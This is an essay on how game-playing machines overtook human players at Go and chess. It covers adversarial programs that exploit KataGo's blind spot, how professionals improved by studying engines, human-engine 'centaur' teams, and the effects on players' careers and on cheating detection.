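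None of these curves includes a human player. Jones writes that computers overtook people on large Hex boards only in 2020, but he could not have calculated that date from his formula without a human rating on the same scale. After the crossover, the curves provide little more information about games against people. Fogelson and colleagues point out that if one company's compute grows faster than another's, the gap between their programs' ratings can widen indefinitely while both programs' scores against the same human approach 100%.

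### How trained opponents beat KataGo

That last prediction depends on the assumption that one number describes a program's results against every opponent. The clearest evidence against this assumption comes from KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. David Wu released it in 2019, and it learns mainly by self-play, like AlphaZero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained other programs, called adversaries, solely to beat KataGo.

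An adversary played its training games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The team could feed positions to that network but did not look at its internal values.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules in use. These wins were close to a technicality, so the team barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, then trained a new adversary.

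The new adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the ordinary version of KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move. The team judged KataGo at that setting to be much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

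Amateurs beat this adversary, which plays Go badly apart from its one trick. A score of 97.3% puts the adversary about 620 Elo points above KataGo, KataGo is far above any amateur, and the amateurs are above the adversary. No set of Elo ratings can describe this circle, because Elo places all players on a single scale.

People could also use the trick. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on the KGS server. He even won after giving it nine stones, the handicap that MoGo had needed to beat a professional in 2008. Others used the trick successfully against four more leading Go programs.

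### How well the defences held

From December 2022, Wu started a small share of KataGo's training games from positions in which the trick was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. After Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved KataGo, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 positions per move, again by capturing a ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They attacked later versions of KataGo that had trained on more of Wu's positions. They also put KataGo through nine rounds in which it learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat it again. Finally, they built a Go program around a vision transformer to check whether the weakness came from the type of neural network that Go programs usually use. The table gives their results alongside the earlier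 ones, with one figure from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI.

| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
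| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows cover several adversaries, so they don't show a single trend. The 91% came from a new attack, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason and the rules then forbade the recapture it needed. The other attacks still relied on capturing a ring of stones.

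The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 positions won only 4% at 4,096, and that version beat every adversary from the earlier rounds. Defending against a known attack took few resources. Each time, however, KataGo learned to handle the examples it had seen but not the general idea, which a human beginner can pick up from a short explanation. Since the vision transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never see the positions that would expose its mistakes, but they did not test this explanation.

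### Whether machines have overtaken people at Go

Adam Gleave, who worked on both studies, now calls these programs "typically superhuman". Wu calls them "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases", according to Scientific American. A forum post about the first study has a stronger title, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*.

Whether machines have overtaken people at Go depends on the test of crossover. AlphaGo won its match against Lee Sedol, and Go programs have been stronger than the best human in ordinary play since about 2017. It is less certain that they can reliably win most games against any human, because they do so only against people who don't know the trick or choose not to use it. KataGo fails the strictest test, that no human has a realistic chance, because an expert could still carry out several of the attacks against the defended programs in 2024. Kasparov's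 plan of preparing for a machine's weaknesses still works in Go, though it did not protect him for long in chess.

The comparison with people is somewhat biased against the machines, because nobody can search for a human professional's weaknesses by playing millions of games against a frozen copy. But amateurs easily see through these particular tricks, so people do not share this weakness. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable, and they did not test their attack on chess engines.

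## How human players' skill changed after machines overtook them

Judged by engine analysis of their moves, professional Go players improved quickly from about 2017, while the best chess players improved slowly over several decades. Researchers use engines because human ratings can't show whether players as a group have improved. Ratings depend only on results between people, so if every professional became equally stronger, everybody's rating would stay the same.

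Players can make better moves without understanding the game better, because they can memorise what an engine recommends. They can also improve without catching up with the machines, which have improved too.

### Scoring human moves with an engine

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, scored each Go move as follows:

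move quality = 100 − (winning chance after the engine's move − winning chance after the human's move)

If the engine's choice gives the player a 55% chance of winning and the player's own move gives 52%, the move scores 97. The engine's choice scores 100. The same engine can score games from 1950 and 2021, so it provides the fixed standard that human ratings lack. Regan's intrinsic performance ratings are similar, but he converts the errors into an Elo rating.

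This method becomes partly circular once players have learned from engines. Suppose an engine slightly overrates an opening move and professionals copy it. Their scores rise, although the move is no better than the one they used to play. Copying engines usually does improve play, because engines are usually right, but the scores may exaggerate the improvement. Engines can also be badly wrong, as KataGo was about its ring of stones. Scoring the moves with a different engine helps only a little, because the leading Go programs all learned by self-play and probably share many preferences.

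### Professional Go players after AlphaGo

*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compares Go games played before and after February 2017, when an update to the program Leela gave the public its first Go engine stronger than any human. The study scored the first 30 moves of 24,973 games played by 1,241 professionals from 2015 to 2019. Before the update, the average move lowered the player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with the engine's choice. Afterwards, the average loss was 0.76 points smaller, a reduction of about 31%. Errors of at least ten points became about a third less common.

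The improvement was gradual. When Choi and colleagues allowed for a trend, they estimated a gain of about 0.15 points in the first full quarter after the update. The gain then grew by about 0.12 points a quarter and reached 1.3 points by the end of 2019.

Professionals are not allowed to consult an engine during a game, so they must have learned these moves beforehand. They also chose the engine's favourite move more often than before. But the scores came from Leela Zero, a successor to Leela that the South Korean national team used for training, so the measure is fully circular because it rates players with the kind of engine they trained with.

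Players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older players. Differences by skill were smaller. The weakest fifth of players cut their losses by up to 49%, and the strongest tenth by up to 45%. Choi and colleagues had no record of who used engines, and older players had access to them too, so the comparison by age probably understates how much engines helped.

Results of games between younger and older players give some evidence that doesn't depend on an engine's evaluation of moves. Younger players scored 53.1% against older ones before 2017 and 58.5% afterwards, equivalent to a gain of 38 rating points. Young players tend to gain on older ones anyway, and after adjusting for other differences, the estimated rise was 2.4 percentage points, or about 17 rating points. Better opening moves explained about a fifth of that rise.

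The younger players' extra gain was also concentrated in the opening, averaging 0.203 points a move over the first 30 moves but only 0.050 over the first 180. If both averages weight every move equally, the extra gain over moves 31 to 180 was about 0.02 points a move. Choi and colleagues suggest that players had most to learn where the position was most uncertain, but memorised openings would produce the same pattern.

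### Novelty and memorisation

Shin and colleagues covered a much longer period, using KataGo to score 5.8 million moves that professionals played from 1950 to 2021. They used at most the first 60 moves of each game. Move quality was almost flat for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, so the rise is unlikely to be the continuation of an older trend.

They also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody in the database had played before. This move should come later in a game as the database grows, and it did until AlphaGo. Then players began to leave known sequences earlier. Novel moves scored 0.61 points below other moves before superhuman engines and only 0.09 points below afterwards, because novel moves had improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60.

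The paper's title attributes better human decisions to novelty, a stronger claim than this result supports. The analysis counts only one move per game as novel, so novel moves can directly account for very little of the overall gain. Leaving known sequences earlier may have helped players in other ways, but Shin and colleagues leave the cause open.

They made several checks on whether players had simply memorised engine moves:

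- About 40% of all human moves matched KataGo's first choice. The other 60% also improved after 2016.
- By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence new to the database, yet moves 21 to 50 improved too.
- Players gave better replies when an opponent departed from the engine's choices.
- Adding 600,000 engine moves to the historical record hardly changed the rise in novelty.

Players therefore did more than replay whole engine games. The checks do less to rule out memorised fragments. Go players learn standard sequences for a single corner, and they can use one in a new full-board position. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice may still have been memorised, because it could be KataGo's second choice or another engine's first. Players could clearly apply what they had learned in new positions, but they may have learned patterns more than principles.

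### Access to engines and AlphaGo's victory

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, but Choi and colleagues found little change in move quality until the following year. The essayist Henrik Karlsson cites an earlier paper by Shin and two co-authors that puts the turning point about 18 months after AlphaGo's victory, around the time the engine Leela Zero appeared. This delay suggests that access to engines mattered more than AlphaGo's victory, because the improvement should have begun in 2016 if players had only needed to learn that much better Go was possible.

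The February 2017 date is not conclusive by itself, because AlphaGo Master finished its 60 online wins against professionals in January, which gave players new superhuman games to study just before Leela's update. Comparisons between groups are better evidence. Shin's earlier paper also looked at professionals serving in the South Korean army, who could not use the open engines. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) report in *Computers and chess masters* that the soldiers did not improve significantly, while players with access did. Military service may also have left the soldiers less time to practice. Choi and colleagues found larger gains in China and South Korea than in Japan, where interest in AlphaGo had been much lower.

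Access to an engine helped players only when the engine was strong enough. Go professionals did not improve after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, which was far weaker than they were. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) compared chess players in Western Europe, who could buy chess computers from 1977, with Soviet players, who got them only from 1989, and similarly found that the computers helped players who were weaker than the machine. The best players could therefore benefit only once a machine had overtaken them and they were able to use it.

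Unlike AlphaGo's published games, an engine at home can show players the winning chance for each candidate move and the replies it predicts. Shin Jin-seo, ranked first in the world in 2020, said that engines had made the old practice of replaying and discussing games with other players "almost meaningless". He uses an engine to check where his winning chance dropped.

How this produces learning is less clear. Karlsson doubted that players study the engine's lines closely and suggested that they absorb patterns through exposure alone. A strong amateur replied that the lines matter a great deal, because a player can try the move that seems to refute the engine's, see why it fails and learn which stone makes the difference. The amateur added that both accounts could be true, since checking many such lines is also a way of absorbing patterns.

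### Are weak professionals now better than earlier champions?

Karlsson originally wrote that within a few years the weakest professionals were better than the strongest players before AI. He corrected this after another writer, Gwern, pointed out that he had mistaken the band around a graph's line for the range of players, when it showed uncertainty about their average. With enough games, researchers can know an average precisely even when individual players differ widely.

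His essay also attributes 40% of the improvement to moves that players could have memorised and 60% to "human moves". Shin and colleagues did not calculate this split. Their 40% is the share of all moves since 1950 that matched the engine's choice.

The figures from Choi and colleagues allow a rough check of the original claim. Players' average losses per move had a standard deviation of 0.67 points, and the gain by the end of 2019 was about 1.3 points, nearly two standard deviations. If players' averages follow a bell curve, the average professional of late 2019 played openings better than all but a few per cent of professionals had before 2017. A weak professional, two standard deviations below average, played them about as well as the average professional had before 2017.

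The claim about the weakest players was therefore wrong, but a milder version about average players may hold for the first 30 moves, as judged by Leela Zero. Even if it does, an average professional today would not necessarily beat Lee Sedol in his prime, because most of a game comes after move 30. The estimate is also rough, because the standard deviation combines games from before and after the update.

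### Slower gains in chess

Bilalić and colleagues looked for similar changes among the world's top 20 chess players in each year from 1985 to 2021, along with the top 20 under the age of 20 and the top 20 over 65. They used Stockfish 16 to score more than 11.6 million moves, half by these players and half by their opponents. They left out fast games, the first ten moves of each game and everything after move 60.

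The top 20 players' accuracy improved steadily from the mid-1990s to the early 2010s, while the juniors' accuracy jumped in about 1999. Powerful home computers, strong engines and internet access to game collections all arrived around that time, so the data can't show which of them mattered most. The juniors were about 200 rating points weaker than the top players, so they probably had more to learn from the engines of the day.

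The ages of new grandmasters fit this account. Bobby Fischer set the record for youngest grandmaster in 1958, at 15 years and 6 months, and it lasted until 1991. By 2002 the record was down to 12 years and 7 months.

Players over 65 also improved sharply in the mid-2010s. Their improvement began before neural-network engines were available, and the researchers think it may only reflect better data, because the early figures for this group are based on far fewer moves.

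The correlation between the top players' accuracy and the rating of the best available engine was 0.75. This is weak evidence that engines caused the players to improve, because any two things that rise over the same decades will be correlated.

Neural-network engines produced no visible gain in the best chess players' move quality, which fell in 2020 and 2021, perhaps because of shorter time limits or the disruption of the pandemic. Magnus Carlsen called AlphaZero his "hero" and began to give up material more often for long-term advantages. He then went 125 games without a loss, from July 2018 to October 2020, although his moves had been most accurate in about 2012 and 2013.

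*Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters* (Bilalic and Vaci, 2024), an earlier conference abstract based on 2.8 million moves, concluded that top players had improved markedly both in the late 1990s and with the neural engines of the late 2010s. It suggested that adult players had benefited most from the neural engines. The larger analysis did not confirm this, although its introduction repeats the claim of two accelerations.

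| Study | Players | Moves scored | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Go professionals, 2015–2019 | first 30 | average loss per move down 31% |
| Shin and colleagues | Go professionals, 1950–2021 | first 60 | flat until 2016, then a sharp rise |
| Bilalić and colleagues | top chess players, 1985–2021 | 11 to 60 | steady rise for the top 20, with jumps for juniors in about 1999 and over-65s in the mid-2010s |

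Bilalić and colleagues suggest that Go players had more to learn. Public Go programs went from amateur to superhuman strength within about two years. Chess engines had already passed the best humans in the mid-2000s, and neural networks added fewer than 30 rating points at first. Some of the difference may also come from which moves the researchers scored. The Go researchers scored openings, where players seem to have learned most from engines, while the chess researchers left out the first ten moves because top players memorise them. If engines mainly improved that memorised preparation, the chess results would miss much of the gain.

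### Whether engines made play more uniform

If everyone studies the same engines, games might start to look alike. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, tested this with 118,348 games between people, played from 1600 to 2024. He classified each game by its first two moves, one by each side, and measured the variety of openings as

diversity = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

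where *p* is the share of games that begin with a given opening, and the sum runs over all openings. Two equally common openings give a diversity of 2. If one of them appears in 90% of games, the figure falls to about 1.4.

Diversity was lowest in 2012, four years before AlphaGo beat Lee, so superhuman engines can't have caused the decline. Beheim links the decline to the internet merging many small communities of players into a few large ones. Diversity rose moderately when superhuman engines arrived. In 2018 players changed their openings unusually fast, but the yearly rate of change soon returned to its earlier level.

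This is compatible with the surge in novelty that Shin and colleagues found, because the measures differ. A game can begin with two very common moves and still depart from all known sequences by the eighth move. Players apparently found new continuations within familiar families of openings.

Engines that had never seen a human game also chose many of the openings people already preferred, in both Go and chess, so agreement between people and engines isn't always a sign of copying. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann et al., 2022) describes a replay of 300 years of Go games with an engine similar to AlphaGo Zero. Its choices matched human moves more and more often over that time, long before anyone could have copied an engine. The agreement then rose steeply from 2017, when such programs became public, most likely because players copied them.

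### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested players' understanding more directly in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They searched AlphaZero's neural network for ideas that are absent from human games and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

When AlphaZero examines a position, its network represents the position as a long list of numbers, *z*. The researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with inferior lines from the same search. They then looked for a direction *v* in this space of numbers that satisfies

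*v* · *z*(preferred line) ≥ *v* · *z*(inferior line)

at each step. Many directions satisfy this condition, so they chose the one with the smallest total of absolute values, which leaves most entries at zero. Such a direction might correspond to an idea that AlphaZero is pursuing, and it can be used to find other positions where the same idea applies.

The researchers kept only ideas that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples and then use in new positions. They also required each idea to fit the patterns in AlphaZero's games better than those in human games. In one example, White has an obvious attack on the king, but AlphaZero slowly moves its pieces to the other side of the board.

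Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of these ideas, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same ideas. Nobody described the ideas in words.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. The final puzzles were new, so they could not have remembered the answers. Scores rose for eight of the 13 ideas, stayed the same for three and fell for two. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about one time in 18.

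Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. The study had no control group, and the final puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters may also have learned only to look for strange moves, though players of their strength do that anyway. The study again counted only AlphaZero's move as correct, and nobody tested whether the training improved results in real games. Still, the result is better evidence of understanding than higher move scores, because the grandmasters had to recognise an idea in an unfamiliar position.

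### The gap between people and machines

Go professionals have closed part of the gap with machines, as measured against a fixed engine, Leela Zero. Before 2017, their first fifteen moves lowered their chance of winning by a total of about 37 percentage points, and afterwards by about 26. The engine estimates that a professional who started level against an opponent that always chose Leela Zero's moves would still, by move 30, have only about a one-in-four chance of winning.

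People have fallen further behind the best chess machine of each year. The highest human rating rose by only 31 points between Kasparov's record and Carlsen's. The top engine's lead over the human record grew by hundreds of points between 2006 and 2023, even after a large correction for humans and engines being rated in separate pools.

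## Mixed teams, careers and audiences after machines became stronger

For years after chess engines became stronger than any human, people could still help them play better. Eventually, a person working with an engine no longer did better than the engine alone. Gwern, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge, counts this as a separate, later stage than a machine beating the best human.

*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a survey of chess research, distinguishes augmentation, where a team of a person and an engine plays better than the person would alone, from synergy, where the team also plays better than the engine would alone. The second crossover happens when synergy ends, so the only useful evidence for it comes from events where teams played against unaided engines.

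People can make a team weaker than its engine because they use up time and make mistakes. In principle, they could avoid this by accepting every move the engine suggests.

### Advanced Chess and the 2005 freestyle tournament

In June 1998 Kasparov played a six-game match in León, Spain, against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov, in which each player could consult a computer. Kasparov called the format Advanced Chess and hoped it would produce the best chess ever played. A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 in fast games without computers, but this match ended 3–3. Kasparov (2010) explained in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that the machines caught both players' tactical mistakes, which cancelled his advantage in calculation. No engine played alone, so the match could not show whether a player with a computer was stronger than a computer by itself. The Independent called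 the match "utterly futile" and said the only decent chess came in the five-minute playoff, when neither player had time to use his laptop.

A better test began in 2005 with the PAL/CSS freestyle tournaments on the chess server Playchess. Entrants could use any mixture of people and computers, and some let an engine play alone. Players called the human-engine teams centaurs. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported that centaurs knocked both entries of Hydra, the machine that beat Michael Adams that year, out of the first tournament. When four entrants were left, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) concluded that the strongest player in the world was a grandmaster with a computer.

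Four days later two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the final 2.5–1.5 against a team of two strong professionals. Cramton's US rating was 1685 and Stephen's was just under 1400. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), they used three ordinary computers, and some people suspected that Kasparov was secretly helping them. He denied it and joked that the rules would probably have allowed help from the devil.

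The winners described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, based on their own experience or on agreement among their engines. Each then explored different lines, and they compared the evaluations of two engines they knew well, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. In the decisive game they followed an idea that Stephen had found in a correspondence game, and were still playing from preparation at move 17. Later they rejected a move that almost all their engines rated best, because another restricted the opponent's queen.

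Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a good way of working could beat both a strong computer and a strong player who used a computer badly. In an interview about his 2017 book *Deep Thinking*, quoted by ChessBase, he went further and said that the best partner for a machine was a good operator rather than a very strong player. The 2005 final is weak evidence for this, because a score of 2.5–1.5 corresponds to a lead of 89 rating points, which four games can't distinguish from luck. The elimination of both Hydra machines is better evidence that people improved on what the machines could do alone in 2005.

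### When people stopped helping at tournament speed

Two years later, mixed teams had a smaller advantage over computers playing alone. In June 2007 a 32-processor computer playing alone came first among 112 entrants in the qualifying stage of the sixth tournament, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). It then came sixth of ten in the final. Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the engine Rybka, won the final with his wife Iweta, an international master, according to Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (2007).

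In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Regan used Stockfish 4, from 2013, to score the quality of moves in 850 performances from the freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008 and in about as many by engines alone from the same years. Freestyle entrants took 85 of the top 100 places when ranked by the share of moves that matched Stockfish's choice, where an even contest would have given them 50. They took slightly less than half when ranked by average error per move. Some of the engine games allowed more thinking time, which favours the engines. The centaurs were probably still ahead in those years, but their lead depends on the measure.

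By 2013 some players doubted that a person working with an engine was still stronger than the engine alone. In Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013), the economist Tyler Cowen listed four ways a person could help: directing the search, spotting positions where engines disagree, managing the clock and preparing traps in the opening. All of these except spotting disagreements become harder to exploit as engines improve. He cited players who thought that people no longer added anything in 90-minute games but still did when they had a day for each move. People had added nothing for some time in games of a minute or less.

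The largest direct comparison of centaurs and unaided engines came soon afterwards, in the Freestyle Battle of 2014. Its 30 entrants each played all the others, with 90 minutes a game plus 15 seconds a move. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) gives the results between centaurs and unaided engines after 18 of the 29 rounds.

| Centaurs' colour | Wins | Draws | Losses | Centaurs' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
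| White | 20 | 30 | 4 | 65% |
| Black | 4 | 29 | 9 | 44% |
| Both | 24 | 59 | 13 | 56% |

The centaurs scored 56% over these 96 games, which corresponds to a lead of 40 rating points, with a 95% range from about zero to 84. They had White more often than Black. If they had played each colour equally often and kept the same scoring rate with each, their lead would have been about 31 points.

Even that lead may not have come from human judgement during the game. Nickel thought the centaurs' advantage came mainly from the opening and almost vanished when they gained nothing there. The centaurs could also use several computers at once. Against Cryptic, a private engine that ran on unusually powerful machines, they scored 15 out of 30.

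One game shows how a person could still contribute by comparing engines. Erdogan Günes had a winning queen check but traded queens and drew, because several engines had rated the check as a draw. In later tests, the engine Houdini took 80 minutes to rate the check as even slightly better for him, while Stockfish took three minutes. His opponent noticed the check on a third engine while Günes was thinking. Günes might have won if he had compared more engines, though a faster computer might also have found the move.

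People also lost games that their engines would have drawn. In *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders*, Molina (2014) listed five games in the tournament in which a blunder clearly changed the result. In three of them, someone clicked on or entered the wrong move. A team of four won the event with 20.5 points out of 29, according to The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014). Alvin Alcala of the Philippines finished second, a point behind. He worked alone, according to Ang's *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* (2014).

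In July 2014 the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky tried to make up for a weaker engine. He used Rybka 3, from 2008, against Stockfish 5, which was rated about 240 points higher, and lost the first two games of their match. He wrote in *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?* that he had blindly followed a bad suggestion from Rybka in one game. In the other he held a blocked position for 55 moves, then grew tired and played Rybka's next choice without checking it. Rybka alone would have been expected to score only 20%, so two losses are little evidence of whether he helped, but they do show that his help was worth much less than he had expected.

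In 2017 an engine called Zor won a freestyle tournament with a $20,000 prize fund, and the best centaur (a human-engine team) came third. So at tournament speed, people probably stopped adding to an engine's strength between 2014 and 2017, about a decade after engines first had a higher rating than any person.

### Correspondence chess

Correspondence chess gives people the best chance of helping an engine, because players have days for each move and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows them to use engines. People also remained helpful for longer there than in other formats.

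Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world correspondence championship, describes the change in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023). Berliner had won the fifth championship with twelve more wins than losses. Edwards won his with two more, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error. As late as 2017, he could beat a leading player with an opening move that seemed to lose a piece. Engines of the time did not detect the move's strength because its point became clear only several moves later.

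In another game from his championship, which began in 2020, Edwards spent 37 moves manoeuvring to make his opponent advance one pawn. He thought he could force it one square further, but this would take more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the game would be a draw under the rules by then. He thought the new neural-network engines had closed most of the remaining gaps, and that slow plans like this might be the last hope for human players.

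The next final produced no wins on the board. It had 17 players and ran from November 2022 to August 2025. Of its 136 games, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) lists 126 as draws and ten as wins awarded because one player, the former champion A. S. Dronov, had died. Ten people shared the title. Since none of the 126 games played out was decisive, the true chance that a game would be decisive was probably below about 2.4%.

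Nickel (2025) wrote in *Not all draws are the same* that about 98% of games in many correspondence tournaments end in draws. He was organising a trial of a different scoring system that gives three points to the player who finishes a drawn game with more material and one point to the opponent.

| Time allowed | Last good evidence that people helped | First good evidence that they did not |
|---|---|---|
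| A minute or less per game | none known | before 2013 |
| About 90 minutes per game | 2014 | 2017 |
| Days per move | championship begun in 2020 | championship begun in 2022 |

The last row is the least certain. All the finalists were people using engines, so their draws show that no person added enough to beat another team. An engine playing alone might still have lost some of those games. A small human contribution is also nearly impossible to detect when almost every game is drawn.

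### The case that people can still contribute

Some researchers think mixed teams still have potential for synergy. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) describes a simulated team made of Maia, a program that imitates human players, and Leela, a much stronger engine. A third component selected which of them would choose each move. The experiments showed a high potential for synergy, so Maia's moves could help if the team used them in the right positions.

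But the same experiments weaken the case for using real people in mixed teams. A network trained by trial and error, without chess expertise, was better than a chess expert at deciding which partner to trust. Cowen described a similar change in Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024). Centaurs had once added value mainly by choosing between engines that disagreed, and a program could now make that choice.

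Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, compared the same people's results in ordinary, centaur and engine tournaments. Their data covered 3,281 competitions, according to the Stockholm School of Economics' *Artificial intelligence both substitutes and complements human capabilities*. Some people were consistently better than others at working with engines, and this skill was unrelated or even negatively related to their skill at ordinary chess. That supports Kasparov's remark about operators, but it doesn't show that the operators beat unaided engines, since a good operator may only interfere less.

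In Go, there is a clearer way for people to help the machine. A person who knows the ring trick could help KataGo avoid it, though this would be useless against an ordinary opponent, who would never try it.

### Chess players, membership and money

Public interest in chess grew after Deep Blue's victory, although Kasparov recalled in 2010 that many people had predicted the public would lose interest. Chess.com, the largest chess site, reached 100 million registered members in December 2022 and passed 200 million in 2025. These are accounts, not active players, and much of the growth came during the pandemic and after the television series *The Queen's Gambit*, neither of which had much to do with engines. Still, the membership shows that decades of superhuman play had not put people off chess.

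Engines made chess easier to learn. Kasparov pointed out that children could now have a top-level opponent at home without a professional trainer, so countries with few coaches could produce prodigies. His example was Magnus Carlsen of Norway, whom he was coaching at the time.

The prize fund for the world chess championship match shrank even as membership grew. Kasparov and Karpov played for $3 million in 1990. In 2024 Gukesh Dommaraju of India and Ding Liren of China played for $2.5 million, of which Gukesh received about $1.35 million. After inflation, the fund had shrunk by about two thirds. Engines need not be the reason, since the 1990 match featured an unusually famous rivalry.

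Leading players have found other sources of income. Carlsen gave up the world title after his 2021 defence, citing a lack of motivation, and turned to faster games, where opening preparation matters less. TechSpot reports that he has also promoted freestyle chess, in which the pieces start on shuffled squares, so memorised engine analysis is of little use. This format is unrelated to the earlier human-engine tournaments of the same name. In 2025 he won $250,000 at the Esports World Cup, a professional video-game competition that had added chess.

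Such sums are a poor guide to the incomes of ordinary professionals, who live mostly on lessons, league fees and small prizes. Reliable figures for their earnings are scarce. In 2010 Kasparov observed that many chess professionals were taking up poker because it paid better. An engine at home replaces some of what a coach used to provide, but many of the millions of new players want lessons, and it is unclear which effect is larger.

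Working with engines never became a profession of its own. The Freestyle Battle's $20,000 in prizes averaged $667 per entrant, or $23 a game, and the winner received $5,500. Nickel said the players kept their regular jobs and met online three evenings a week.

### Go after AlphaGo

More than 200 million people watched AlphaGo play Lee Sedol in 2016, according to Hassabis, but that figure does not show how many of them took up Go.

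In Japan, Go was declining before AlphaGo's match with Lee. According to surveys for the annual Leisure White Paper, the number of players fell from more than ten million in the early 1980s to about 2.5 million in 2015, and it has fallen further since. For 2024, the sponsors of the Honinbo, Japan's oldest Go title, cut the winner's prize from 28 million yen to 8.5 million and shortened the final from seven games to five. The main sponsor is a newspaper, and the years-long decline in Japanese newspaper readership explains the cuts more directly than AI does.

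Myongji University in South Korea opened the first university department of Go in 1997, and it became one of the country's main centres for studying the game. The department stopped admitting students in 2025, when the university was short of money and fewer young people were playing. China also has a large professional scene, but the Japanese and Korean cases don't show how it has fared.

Go did not repeat the boom in chess, but its declines don't show that AlphaGo caused the difference. Chess also had an international language of commentary, popular online teachers and a hit television series. Go's audience was concentrated in three countries, and in Japan it was ageing.

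AI contributed directly to Lee's retirement in November 2019, at 36. He told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became the best player, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". In 2024 he told the New York Times that he could no longer enjoy the game. He had learned Go as an art in which people admired originality, and he felt that AI had removed much of that. He had other grievances too, and had quit the South Korean players' association in 2016 over its share of players' earnings.

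Lee's farewell match was against HanDol, a South Korean program. He won the first game with a two-stone handicap, then lost an even game and another with two stones. In a March 2026 essay for the tenth anniversary of the AlphaGo match, Hassabis listed Lee as an adjunct professor at UNIST, a science university in Ulsan, South Korea. The rest of the essay is about AlphaGo's influence on science, and Hassabis doesn't discuss what happened to other Go professionals.

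Lee's reaction was not typical. Most professionals kept competing and began to train with engines, and their opening play improved sharply.

### Cheating and the loss of expert authority

Freestyle tournaments allowed computer help, but it is cheating elsewhere, and anyone with a phone can get it. In 2019 the grandmaster Igors Rausis was photographed using a phone in a toilet cubicle during a tournament, and he admitted cheating. In 2020 South Korea's Go association suspended a 13-year-old professional for a year for using an engine in an online game. Karlsson mentions a champion of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, who was accused of receiving moves through a hidden vibrating device.

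Organisers search players, and delay the broadcast of moves so that helpers can't analyse them in time. Chess sites also test the moves themselves, and Regan has developed one of the best-known methods. The idea is to estimate how often an honest player of a given rating would choose the engine's move, and then see whether the suspect did so much more often:

*z* = (observed matches − expected matches) / standard deviation

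Suppose honest players at some level choose the engine's move half the time. Over 200 moves they should match it about 100 times, with a standard deviation of about seven. Someone who matches it 125 times is about 3.5 standard deviations above that average, and luck alone produces a result that high about once in 4,300 cases. A site that checks 100,000 honest players should therefore expect about 23 such results, so investigators need a higher threshold or other evidence.

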